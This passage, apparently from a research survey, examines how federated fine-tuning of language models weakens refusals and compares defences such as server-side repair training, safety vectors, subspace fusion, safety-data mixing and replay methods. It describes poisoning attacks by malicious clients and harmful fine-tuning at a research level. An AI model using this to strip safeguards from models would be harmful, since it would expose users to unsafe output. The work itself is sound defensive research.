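Oh and Bui also suggest that clients may weaken different parts of a model's alignment, so that the average behaves inconsistently. Suppose one client moves the model by 1 in a direction that affects refusals about malware, and another moves it by 1 in a direction that affects refusals about fraud. The average moves by 0.5 in both directions. It is therefore damaged on both topics, but under the squared approximation its total loss is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, half the loss of either client's own model.

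### Differences between clients

The shared part $e$ is the mean over all clients, so it can be positive even if most clients do no harm. If nine clients don't affect refusals and the tenth weakens them by 3, the mean is 0.3. Averaging cuts the tenth client's effect to a tenth in each round, but after ten rounds the total is 3.0, as much as that client did alone in one round. Harmless datasets differ widely in how much they weaken refusals, so such a federation is quite possible.

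Partial participation makes the outcome depend on chance. If the server picks three of these ten clients in each round, the damaging client moves the average by 1.0 whenever it takes part. In ten rounds it will take part about three times, but one to five times would be normal. Two runs with identical clients could therefore have quite different safety scores. Averaging only three clients also cancels much less of the part of the update peculiar to each client than averaging all ten, since its standard deviation falls only from 1 to 0.58.

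In federated learning theory, differences between clients cause error that adding more clients cannot remove. Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning*, apply existing results to a single round of averaging with convex losses. In their bound, one of the error terms that come from random batches shrinks as the number of clients grows, but the term for disagreement between the clients' data does not. The bound covers error on the clients' own tasks, so if their data contains no refusals, the joint model could be the best possible for those tasks and still have lost its refusals.

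### The number of local steps

The curvature argument of Springer and colleagues gives a reason to think that local steps matter. In its two-weight example, training moved a harmless weight $x$, and this movement caused drift in a second weight $y$, on which refusals depend. The example can be extended to federated learning by giving each of $K$ clients its own harmless weight and having them all share $y$. Each client trains for a total time $N$, divided into rounds of length $t$, and all clients take part in every round.

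If the server merges the models only once, at the end, each client has moved its own weight by $N$ and caused a drift of $\gamma N^2/2$ in $y$. Every client's drift has the same sign, so the average keeps it in full. If the server averages more often, each harmless weight advances by only $t/K$ per round, because only one client in $K$ is moving it. The weights stay smaller, and so does the drift they cause. Adding up the rounds gives a total drift of

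$$\gamma\left(\frac{N^2-Nt}{2K}+\frac{Nt}{2}\right)$$

With ten clients and $N = 1$, the drift is $0.5\gamma$ if the server averages once and $0.095\gamma$ if it averages in each of ten rounds. The model learns the same amount in both cases, since each harmless weight ends at 0.1. If all the clients were learning the same thing, the drift would be $\gamma N^2/2$ however often the server averaged.

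For a fixed amount of local training, more rounds could mean less damage, whereas one might expect more damage from the compounding argument. The calculation is a toy example, and none of the federated studies both varied the number of local steps and measured an aligned model's refusals.

### Safety scores during a federated run

Ma and colleagues come closest to tracking safety over time, because they scored their model after every 100 rounds as the clients moved from one safety topic to the next. The table shows MD-Judge scores on the first topic, physical and public safety.

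| Method | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 300 rounds | 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 41.26 | 41.72 | 33.57 | 40.33 |
| Step-level detector | 85.31 | 96.04 | 43.12 | 94.17 |
| Adapted detector | 92.31 | 97.67 | 88.81 | 95.10 |

Under all three methods, the safety score fell while the clients trained on the third topic, deception about property and identity, and recovered on the fourth, rather than declining steadily. With the step-level detector, the score fell by 53 points and then rose by 51.

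Some clients in these runs were malicious, so the results do not show what happens when all the data is harmless. The benign clients' data also contained safe answers, which could rebuild refusals that earlier rounds had weakened. Without such examples, the score may not recover. In these runs, a round could raise or lower the score depending on the data, so extrapolating from a few rounds is risky.

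Comparing federations of different sizes does not settle the question either. Ye and colleagues report scores for 50 and 100 clients, but they used a pretrained model. Also, how much the client updates cancel out depends on how many clients the server averages in each round, not on the total number in the federation.

### Evidence from merging models once

Model merging combines the weights of separately fine-tuned models without further training, and researchers have measured its effect on safety more directly. Tao, Mason and colleagues show that one popular method, task arithmetic, is equivalent to a single round of FedAvg. It adds the models' updates $\tau_i$ to the original weights $\theta_0$:

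$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}\tau_i$$

An equal average corresponds to $\lambda = 1/K$. With $\lambda = 1$ and five models, merging would add the shared part five times, giving 1.5 instead of 0.3 in the earlier example. A merging experiment is therefore weak evidence about FedAvg unless it uses similar scaling.

Wang and colleagues divided data among 10 or 20 clients and compared a single merge with three rounds of FedAvg, using the same total number of local steps. For Llama-13B with LoRA, trained on instruction data, accuracy on the MMLU exam was 47.93% after one merge and 46.83% after three rounds. On MT-Bench, however, the same two models differed substantially, scoring 4.27 after one merge and 2.68 after three rounds. When the clients trained all the weights, Llama-13B's average MT-Bench score was lower after one merge (3.06) than after three rounds (3.37).

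They also derive an upper bound on the difference between the two resulting sets of weights. The bound grows with the number of clients, the total number of local steps and the relative size of the weight changes. It leaves out learning rates, so it can't show whether one merge closely approximates 100 rounds. Even if the two models had similar task scores, they could differ in safety. When Kim and colleagues added noise to an aligned model, refusals failed well before ordinary answers did.

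*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports the most reassuring result. For both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, it tested ten pairwise merges of five task-specific models. The average attack success rate on plain AdvBench requests was 0.0 for both sizes, so merging two models evidently doesn't always destroy refusals. But if the fine-tuned models had kept their refusals before the merge, this result doesn't show whether averaging can undo damage.

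*AlignMerge* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues as showing that common merging methods can produce highly misaligned models even when every component is safe. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites work by Hammoud and colleagues from the same year as showing that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. If both refer to the same study, they disagree about whether all the merged models were safe. This difference matters most here because an experiment with a misaligned component would resemble a federation with a malicious client.

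*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* also fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to classify prompts as harmful and another to refuse harmful prompts, then merged the two in four ways. The two updates were nearly at right angles, yet according to the paper's title "refusal overwrites recognition". Averaging weights therefore does not always average behaviour, which is another reason for caution about the one-direction example. However, the experiment used only one small model, and merging preserved refusal rather than removing it.

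Other studies report that merging restores safety, but they include a safe model in the merge. Farn, Su and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models with LoRA on reasoning, medical, coding and tool-use data, with three random seeds each, in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024). Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate in every case. Mixing the fine-tuned weights with the original ones often brought the rate back close to its original level while keeping most or all of the gain on the task. *SafeMERGE* (2025) restores safety by merging only the degraded layers with the corresponding layers of a safety-aligned model, which requires first training that model on safety data.

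The effect of merging depends on which models are merged. When *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their pretrained versions, the scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards those of the pretrained models. Averaging a fine-tuned model equally with its aligned original halves the whole update, so a shared part of 0.3 becomes 0.15. Averaging 100 fine-tuned clients leaves the shared part at 0.3, because FedAvg does not include the original in the average. From the second round on, the clients no longer start from the original either.

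## The view that the server should repair the aggregated model

A server that runs FedAvg holds the aggregated model, even under secure aggregation. Before anyone uses the model, the server can train it further on harmful requests paired with safe answers, or edit its weights. The server needs no client data for this, and it doesn't have to know which client, if any single one, caused a loss of safety. Repair can therefore also address damage that all the clients share, which averaging preserves and robust aggregation rules let through.

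Ye and colleagues proposed that the server repair the aggregated model after robust averaging failed to stop their attack. They advise federations to make safety training on the server the final step before releasing a model.

### Three sources of repair data

In one method, the server waits until the last round, then trains the aggregated LoRA adapter for 500 more steps on 1,000 examples. These include harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful answers. The ordinary requests should keep the model from becoming less useful. The repair takes half as many steps as the federated training, which takes the shared model through 1,000 steps.

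The examples can come from three places:

- At Level 1, the server samples them from an existing dataset.
- At Level 2, an outside language model writes them. In the experiments this was Mistral-7B-Instruct.
- At Level 3, the aggregated model writes them itself.

Levels 2 and 3 use the same procedure. The server asks the writing model for questions that a malicious user might ask, ten at a time, until it has enough. It then gives each question to the writing model with a note that the question is dangerous and needs a safe response. The training example pairs the answer with the question alone, so the repaired model learns to answer safely without the note. For the ordinary examples, the writing model writes everyday questions and answers them directly.

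The most relevant test is the one without attackers, in which all ten clients held WildChat data.

| Model | Rule | MD-Judge | Reward model | MT-1 (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no repair | 79.04 | 43.27 | −1.63 | 4.75 |
| Level 1 | 76.35 | 41.35 | −1.67 | 4.89 |
| Level 2 | 82.31 | 74.62 | −1.33 | 4.24 |
| Level 3 | 88.08 | 69.62 | −1.16 | 4.65 |

According to MD-Judge, the unrepaired model answered 225 of the 520 AdvBench requests safely. Level 2 raised this to 388 and Level 3 to 362, while Level 1 lowered it to 215, a change small enough to be noise.

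This is good evidence that a server can make a benign federation's model much safer. It is weaker evidence that a server can restore lost refusals, because the federation started from the pretrained Llama-2 and the repair mostly taught the model something new. Restoring an aligned model's refusals may be easier, since Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to undo the effect of 100 harmless ones.

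### Why the existing dataset did not help

Ye and colleagues neither name the Level 1 dataset nor explain why it failed, but their scores suggest it failed because it barely reduced the model's main weakness, apologising and then helping. Before the repair, at least 186 answers contained a refusal phrase but were still unsafe according to MD-Judge. There were at least 182 such answers after Level 1, compared with 40 after Level 2 and 96 after Level 3.

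The same thing happened when three of the ten clients trained on BeaverTails. With Level 1, 97 more answers contained refusal phrases, but only 27 more answers were safe. The model apparently learned from the dataset how to start a refusal, but not to refuse. The dataset's safe answers may have resembled those in the chat logs, or the sample may have contained too few harmful requests.

The generated answers were probably clearer. In the paper's example, the model's answer to a question about hacking a phone is that this is illegal. Such answers are safe but contain no stock apology, which may be why MD-Judge scores were often higher than Rule scores after Level 2 repairs of attacked models.

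Another possibility is that the generated data resembled the test. AdvBench consists of plainly worded harmful instructions, and the writing model produces questions of the same kind. All the safety scores in the study come from AdvBench, so it's unclear how well the repaired models would handle requests disguised as role play, for example. Pairing the Level 1 requests with answers generated by the Level 2 method would show whether the answers or the requests made the difference.

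### How much the starting point matters

If the server doesn't know how much damage the clients did, a repair should work for many levels of damage. The MD-Judge scores below compare the benign WildChat federation with four attacked ones.

| Benign data | Harmful data | No repair | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | None | 43.27 | 41.35 | 74.62 | 69.62 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 12.31 | 17.50 | 82.12 | 57.69 |
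| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 5.78 | 13.27 | 72.50 | 62.12 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 25.96 | 44.23 | 84.23 | 72.88 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 11.35 | 34.32 | 83.08 | 72.69 |

With Level 2, every model's final score was between 72 and 85, and three of the four attacked models finished above the benign one. When one to four clients in ten were malicious, Level 2 gave Rule scores between 74 and 83, with no downward trend as the number of malicious clients rose. In another test, seven models trained with different averaging rules scored between 23 and 28 before the repair and between 82 and 89 after it. The final score seems to depend more on the repair data than on how the model was trained beforehand.

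(In the MaliciousGen runs, the defence had an unrealistic advantage. Ye and colleagues used the same generated harmful questions for the attack and the repair, and only the answers differed. This probably mattered little, because Level 2 did at least as well against BeaverTails.)

Level 3 depends more on the state of the model, because the model generates its own training examples. With WildChat, it reached 69.62 in the benign federation but 57.69 and 62.12 in the attacked ones. Benign federations are better suited to self-repair because their models are more likely to respond to the safety note with a real refusal. This makes Level 3 useful there when the server cannot or does not want to rely on an outside model.

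### What repair costs

Ye and colleagues conclude that their method improves safety without sacrificing helpfulness. This is roughly right for Level 3 in the benign federation, where MT-1 fell from 4.75 to 4.65. The drop to 4.24 with Level 2 is harder to dismiss, because it is just below the range of 4.36 to 4.75 for the unrepaired models trained in that federation with FedAvg and the six robust rules.

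Across the four attacked federations in the table, Level 2 changed MT-1 by between −0.27 and +0.09, and Level 3 lowered it by between 0.07 and 0.41. The repair seems to lower MT-1 slightly on average, but single runs can't measure the drop well. When half of each benign client's data was programming instructions and three clients attacked, Level 2 raised the share of coding problems solved from 14.63% to 17.68%. The repair evidently did not erase what the model had learned from the clients, although it was poor at programming either way.

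Federated training is still needed for helpfulness. When Ye and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama-2 on Level 2 data alone, it was safer but less helpful than a model trained normally on one client's data.

Li and colleagues, who ran federations of aligned chat models with medical and maths data, are much less optimistic. They present repair as training by the server after the federation has finished, but they simulated it by having only three "alignment clients" participate in the last four of about 14 rounds. These clients trained on CAI-Conversation-Harmless, a dataset of AI-generated safety conversations. This quickly undid the effect of an earlier attack, bringing attack success rates below 10%, close to their initial level.

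Repair also reduced the models' accuracy on other tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had been learning to answer medical questions, and its accuracy on them fell by up to 3%. Its accuracy on maths problems, which were not part of its training, fell by 20%. The paper's abstract states that repair "significantly sacrifices" accuracy on the target task, but the loss there was small and the loss on maths was large. The maths loss matters more if the server's operator wants a general assistant.

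The experiment doesn't show that safety training in particular caused the loss in maths ability. The models were already getting worse at maths while they trained on medical data, and a few rounds on any narrow dataset might have added to the decline. A control run with ordinary conversations in the last rounds would separate the two effects.

The two studies also used different repair methods. Ye and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into the repair data. The alignment clients in the other study trained only on safety conversations, at a learning rate of 0.001, which is 20 times the starting rate that Ye and colleagues used for federated training. Either difference could explain why the repair did little harm in one study and much more in the other. A server could test both explanations with little computation by adding ordinary examples and lowering the learning rate.

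### Which training method restores refusals best

Both groups trained the model to reproduce safe answers. The alternative is preference training, where each example pairs a better and a worse answer to the same request. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods by deliberately making aligned models unsafe and then trying to repair them. The repairs used 950 examples from one safety dataset or 500 from another, with equal numbers from each category of harm. Three judge models voted on the answers to 1,900 harmful questions.

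Direct preference optimisation (DPO) generally restored safety best. For a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it lowers the loss

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before the repair and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls when the safe answer becomes more probable relative to the unsafe one than it was in the frozen copy. The model does not have to imitate the safe answer word for word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO generalises better than methods that copy the training answers, which may pick up surface patterns. If they are right, DPO might also avoid the Level 1 problem of learning the apology without the refusal.

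Using DPO in a federation calls for caution. It had the strongest effect except on models made unsafe by LoRA or QLoRA (LoRA on a compressed model), and most federated clients train with LoRA. It also noticeably reduced the general ability of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though not of Gemma-2-9B.

Repairing a model that doesn't need it can do harm, as the results for Gemma show. Five of the six methods had failed to make Gemma unsafe. When the researchers then applied safety training to these largely intact models, LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO, another preference method, made them less safe. Benign clients may also leave refusals almost intact, and a server that automatically repaired such a model could do more harm than the clients had. The server should therefore test the model before the repair as well as after it.

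The choice of data mattered here too. The dataset of 950 examples covering 19 categories of harm worked better than the dataset of 500 covering ten. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger dataset's size and coverage, but the two datasets also came from different sources.

### Whether LoRA avoids the cost

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that a server could avoid most of the loss of ability by repairing the model with LoRA, which restricts how training can change the weights. They studied reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often lose safety as they learn to do so. Training all the weights on harmful requests paired with refusals made three such models safe but worse at maths, science and coding. Training with LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close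 to its original level, with slight drops in some tests.

With rank-1 LoRA, where each change to a weight matrix is the product of one column and one row, the 14-billion-parameter model reached the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning. Changing only 16 middle layers out of 48 worked almost as well as changing all of them. Training all the weights instead spread the changes in most layers over many directions, with a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Many of those changes probably did nothing for safety and interfered with reasoning.

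Stable rank, which they also call intrinsic dimension, measures how evenly a matrix $M$ spreads its effect over different directions:

$$\operatorname{intdim}(M)=\frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared strengths of all the directions, and the denominator is the squared strength of the strongest one. A matrix with 100 equally strong directions has an intrinsic dimension of 100, while a matrix with one dominant direction has a value near 1.

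In a simplified model of fine-tuning, they prove that the damage to the old ability is at most about

$$C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\operatorname{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{base}})}$$

where $\Theta_{\text{base}}$ is the matrix for the old ability, $C$ is the loss from always predicting zero, and $\Delta$ is the number of ranks beyond what the safety task needs. If safety needs rank 1 and the server chooses rank 2, then $\Delta=1$. With an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the bound is less than 1% of $C$. With 1.2 it is 83%, which guarantees very little. The theory therefore predicts that LoRA will protect abilities that depend on many directions, as reasoning plausibly does.

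The restriction to reasoning models matters because LoRA no longer offered a good balance between safety and usefulness when Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave the same kind of safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model. They think following instructions is a lower-dimensional skill, but they tested only one such model, a small one, and did not measure the skill's dimension.

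Most of the federations studied so far train models to follow instructions or answer questions, so they are closer to the case in which LoRA gave disappointing results. Li and colleagues also used LoRA for their repair, and their model still lost 20% of its accuracy on maths, so LoRA alone does not prevent repair from reducing accuracy. There is more reason to expect a repair with little loss when a federation trains a reasoning model, although no one has tested this.

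### Editing the weights

A server can also change the weights directly. The simplest edit adds a "safety vector" $v$, a set of weight changes that makes a model safer:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{agg}}+\alpha v,\qquad v=\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{agg}}$ is the aggregated model, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repair, and $\theta_{\text{unsafe}}$ is a version of the aligned model that no longer refuses harmful requests, for instance because it was trained on harmful answers. The server can compute $v$ once and add it to any model with the same architecture and a common origin. It needs an aligned model, an unsafe counterpart and a few test prompts to choose $\alpha$.

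Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, point out that RESTA, a method of this kind, works well only if the unsafe data behind its vector is representative and the vector matches how fine-tuning damaged the model. This is a particular concern with benign clients, because a vector that describes the damage from harmful answers might fit poorly when the damage came from medical questions.

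Their own method, subspace-oriented model fusion, starts from what the clients actually changed. With $\theta_0$ for the aligned model that the federation started from, the total change is $\delta=\theta_{\text{agg}}-\theta_0$. The method decides for each weight how much of this change to keep. For a single fine-tuned model, the basic form is

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_0+\lambda\,(m\odot\delta)$$

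where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, $\lambda$ is an overall strength and $m$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1. Where the mask is 0, the weight returns to its aligned value. Where it is 1, the client training survives, scaled by $\lambda$.

To find the mask, the method gives every weight a trainable score $w_i$ and keeps the change to that weight with probability $\sigma(w_i)$. The binary choice to keep or drop a change has no gradient, so training replaces it with a smooth approximation. The method adjusts the scores by DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers while the model's weights stay fixed.

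A federated server is well placed to do this because it already has $\theta_0$ and $\theta_{\text{agg}}$. The method can also combine several fine-tuned models under one mask, but the server would then need each client's update. Secure aggregation hides those updates, so the server would have to treat the aggregate as a single fine-tuned model, which the method allows.

The main difficulty is size. The mask has one score for every weight that clients change, so it needs seven billion scores if they change every weight in a seven-billion-weight model. With LoRA, the server would have to multiply out $BA$ before masking it. The masked change is generally no longer the product of two thin matrices, so the server could not send it back to clients as a small adapter.

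Yi and colleagues report that their method restored safety without notably reducing performance in three languages, in coding or in maths. They tested individual fine-tuned models and merged ones. Merging resembles a single round of FedAvg, so their results are relevant here, but they didn't test a model that had been through many rounds of averaging.

Random edits are a poor substitute. DARE, another method they discuss, sets randomly chosen weight changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Yi and colleagues object that this helps only when the discarded changes are the unsafe ones. On average, the edited update equals the original, so a harmful direction keeps its expected strength.

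### Whether safety has directions of its own

Weight editing works best if a model's refusals depend on a few directions in its weights that have little to do with its other abilities. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $x$ for the clients' task and $y$ for refusals. Federated training moves it from the aligned point $(0,0)$ to $(1,-0.6)$, so it learns the task but loses some of its refusals. If the safety vector is $(0,1)$, adding 0.6 times that vector gives $(1,0)$, which fully restores the refusals without undoing what the model learned about the task.

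Now suppose the only available safety vector is $(-0.6,0.8)$. Adding 0.75 times this vector restores $y$ but also lowers $x$ by 0.45, which leaves the repaired model at $(0.55,0)$. Refusals return completely, but the model loses almost half of what the clients taught it because the vector mixes safety with the task.

Some evidence supports separate directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite work that found safety-critical weights in a low-rank subspace, and other work that found one or a few directions in a model's internal activity that controlled refusals. Their rank-1 result shows that a very small change can add refusals to a reasoning model. They also mention a method that projects LoRA updates into a "safety subspace" computed from the difference between aligned and unaligned models. A server could compute this difference for any model whose developer has released both versions, as Meta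 did with Llama 2.

But a small change that adds refusals is not necessarily the reverse of the change that removed them, and it may also affect other abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume in their proof that the inputs relevant to safety and those relevant to the old ability lie in perpendicular directions, so the proof is not evidence that they do. The failure on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct suggests that the two are sometimes poorly separated.

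Two other findings count against a clean separation. Yi and colleagues cite an experiment in which freezing the regions that seemed critical for safety did not protect a model from harmful fine-tuning. If refusals depended only on those regions, freezing them should have worked. Springer and colleagues measured how far LoRA training had moved models along sensitive directions and found no clear relationship between that distance and harmfulness.

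An edit can be useful even if it doesn't perfectly separate safety from the task. In the two-weight example, a vector of $(-0.1,0.995)$ would restore refusals while losing only 6% of the task. The result depends on how much the safety vector overlaps with the particular task, which could differ between a federation of hospitals and a federation of programmers. Editing is therefore hard to recommend as a standard step without measuring both safety and task accuracy each time.

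### What each method needs

Only repair by further training has been tested in federated learning, and only Ye and colleagues' method has a published result for a federation without attackers.

| Method | What the server needs besides the aggregated model | Models in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | An existing dataset of ordinary and safety examples | Federated, with and without attackers |
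| Level 2 | An outside language model | Federated, with and without attackers |
| Level 3 | Nothing | Federated, with and without attackers |
| Alignment rounds (Li and colleagues) | Safety conversations, and clients to train on them | Federated, after an attack |
| DPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Pairs of safer and less safe answers | Single models made unsafe on purpose |
| LoRA on refusals (Xue and Mirzasoleiman) | Harmful requests with refusals | Single reasoning models |
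| Subspace fusion (Yi and colleagues) | The original aligned model and pairs of safe and unsafe answers | Single and merged models |

Level 3 is a sensible first choice for a server with few resources because it needs no outside data and did well in the benign test. It still needs to be tested on a chat model that was aligned before benign clients trained it.

### Repair after every round or once at the end

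Ye and colleagues repair the model once, after the last round. A server could instead do a little safety training after every round, before sending the model back to the clients. A simple calculation shows the possible advantage. Suppose that each round lowers the safety rate by $e$ and that a repair recovers a fraction $\rho$ of whatever has been lost. After $T$ rounds, a single repair leaves a loss of

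$$(1-\rho)\,Te$$

With a repair after every round, the remaining loss $L_t$ follows

$$L_{t+1}=(1-\rho)(L_t+e)$$

and settles at $(1-\rho)e/\rho$. If each of 100 rounds costs 0.3 points and a repair recovers 80%, one repair at the end leaves a loss of 6 points, while repairing every round leaves less than 0.1.

This calculation assumes that a repair always recovers the same fraction. The Level 2 results suggest otherwise, because models with very different amounts of damage ended up with similar scores. With a repair this strong, letting damage accumulate may do little harm to the final model. The Level 1 results fit the calculation better, since models that started less safe generally finished less safe.

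Repeated repair could also become less effective. Zhang and colleagues made Llama-3.1 unsafe and then repaired it five times, using ORPO each time. The model tended to be slightly less safe after each repair, and its general ability declined modestly. Harmful training also became less effective over the five cycles, so each process seemed to leave changes in the model that weakened the other. Each cycle used deliberately harmful data, however, and a round of benign training would probably leave much smaller changes.

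The amount of computation depends on how often the server repairs the model and how many steps each repair takes. Repeating the full 500 steps after each of 100 rounds would take 50,000 steps, compared with 3,000 by all the clients together. Five steps per round would total 500, the same as a single repair at the end. The clients would also keep training on their task between repairs, which might limit the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues saw when safety training came last. But the next round of client training could weaken the refusals again, so the server would still need to finish with a repair.

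None of these studies compared repairing the model during training with repairing it once at the end. If nobody uses the model until training ends, a single repair at the end is simpler and better supported by evidence. Repair during training matters more when clients use the shared model between rounds, or when the federation has no planned end, because unsafe intermediate versions would reach users.

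### When clients personalise the repaired model

Neither schedule protects a model that clients continue to train after delivery. For example, a hospital may fine-tune the repaired model on its own letters to match its style. This is ordinary single-party fine-tuning, and the server cannot repair the result because the hospital does not send it back.

Guo and colleagues gave two Llama-3.1 models extra safety training, so these models resemble a repaired model. Both started with a perfect safety score, but after LoRA training on just 100 everyday examples, they answered more harmful requests than the version without extra safety training did. The model given only 256 safety examples answered the most. A perfect score after repair therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests after further training, and a repair that uses few safety examples may be especially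 fragile.

More safety data on the server might make the refusals last longer, but even the version with about 10,000 safety examples lost many of them once the everyday data grew to 5,000. The server could send its safety vector with the model so that clients could add it again after personalising. Each client would then have to apply the vector, choose its strength and check the result, which makes protection part of the client's own training.

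## The view that protection belongs in each client's training

The argument for protecting refusals on the clients is that the damage happens during local training, before the server averages the updates. If each client also trains on a few refusals, or limits how its model can depart from the aligned one, less damage enters the average. A client can also use the same protection when it personalises the model after the federation ends.

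A simple calculation shows why a little protection might be enough. Suppose that ordinary examples weaken refusals by 0.003 units at each training step, and that safety examples reverse 1% of the accumulated weakening at each step. The safety examples have almost no effect while the model still refuses reliably, but their effect grows as refusals weaken, until the two effects cancel at a total weakening of $0.003/0.01 = 0.3$ units. Without safety examples, the total would reach 3.0 units after 1,000 steps. Averaging the clients' updates preserves the protective effect, as it does shared damage, because every update contains it. Real training may not be this regular, but the example explains how a few refusals could limit the damage from hundreds of ordinary answers.

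### Mixing safety examples into the clients' data

Safety-data mixing adds harmful requests with safe answers to a client's training data. The clearest federated comparison comes from two runs without attackers in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*. Ten clients each held 500 examples based on Alpaca and trained a LoRA adapter for the pretrained Llama2-7B over 30 rounds. In one run, 15 of each client's examples (3%) were safety examples.

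| Clients' data | MD-Judge (safety) | MT-1 (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 38.5 | 4.24 |
| 3% safety examples | 95 | 4.23 |

This is a very large difference for 15 examples per client, and helpfulness did not change. But the model was a pretrained one, so the comparison does not test how well the same 15 examples would preserve existing refusals. Preserving them may well be easier, since Guo and colleagues quickly restored an aligned model's refusals.

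The clients also repeated their data far more than in most federations. Each client made ten passes over its examples in every round, so by the end it had trained on each safety example 300 times. A model might learn much less from 15 examples if it saw each one only nine or ten times, as in the federation of Ye and colleagues.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* argues for safety training on the clients rather than on the server because the server lacks the clients' data, and training on safety data alone could make the model forget what the clients taught it. A server can reduce this risk by adding ordinary examples of its own, as Ye and colleagues did, but these will rarely match the clients' tasks as closely as the clients' own data.

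### Which safety examples to add

The choice of safety examples matters most when there are few of them. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as a single party on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 examples from a public safety dataset.

They first used a classifier to sort the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. When they added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests improved safety most. A language model then labelled the examples by category of harm. Their most reliable rule, SSS-B, draws refusals evenly from all the categories. The table compares SSS-B with random selection on a set of SALAD-Bench requests strengthened with attack techniques. On this set, the model trained without safety examples had an attack success rate of about 58%.

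| Safety examples added | As a share of the Alpaca data | Random selection | SSS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.75% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.25% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

SSS-B beat random selection at every size, but its advantage was never more than about seven points and nearly disappeared by 500 examples. Increasing the number of random examples from 150 to 250 helped more than choosing the 150 well. The ranking among the selective rules is also uncertain. Cossim, which picks examples whose wording resembles labelled examples of each category, had the lowest attack success rate at 50, 250 and 1,000 examples, but each of its figures comes from one run.

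(The paper's abstract mentions a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% more data. The matching result in its tables took 100 examples, which is 0.5%.)

These rules would require little extra work from clients, because the selection uses only the safety dataset. The server could label the examples once and send each client a finished selection. BeaverTails has 14 categories of harm, so 15 examples would cover each category about once. The server could also send different examples to different clients, so that the federation as a whole trains on a more varied set than any one client holds.

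### Constraints from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on a new task without losing an old one. *Unforgotten Safety* treats refusing harmful requests as the old task. It aligned Llama-2-7B with 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data for maths, sentiment classification or programming. Methods that replay or consult safety data could use a stored set of safety examples 5% the size of the new data.

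Dark experience replay, or DER, stores the aligned model's output scores for its safety examples. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty to the ordinary loss,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the scores that the model now gives to each possible next word of a stored refusal, $z$ for the scores the aligned model gave, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. Matching all the scores carries more information than copying the words of the refusal.

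A-GEM compares gradients instead. At each step it computes the gradient $g$ of the task loss and the gradient $s$ of the loss on stored safety examples. If their product $g^\top s$ is negative, the task step would make refusals less likely, and A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

$$g' = g-\frac{g^\top s}{s^\top s}\,s$$

With $g=(1,-0.6)$ and $s=(0,1)$, the result is $(1,0)$, so the model still learns the task but the step no longer damages refusals. A-GEM repeats the comparison at every step, so it can still correct the task gradient if it turns towards sensitive directions later in training. Springer and colleagues raise this later turn as a problem for defences that check only the first steps.

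The other methods work as follows:

- Refresh Learning replays stored refusals, but before each training step it briefly "unlearns", with added noise, to avoid memorising them too closely.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety examples. It keeps the model's internal state on the client's own data close to that of the aligned model.
- Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight according to how important the weight was for safety.
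- MagMax trains without protection and then merges the result with the aligned model, keeping the larger of the two changes to each weight.

In the table, each cell gives results for maths, sentiment and programming in that order. The attack success rates are averages over three benchmarks.

| Method | Attack success rate (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0, 6.2, 46.4 | 24.8, 95.4, 20.7 |
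| DER | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 | 22.0, 94.4, 18.9 |
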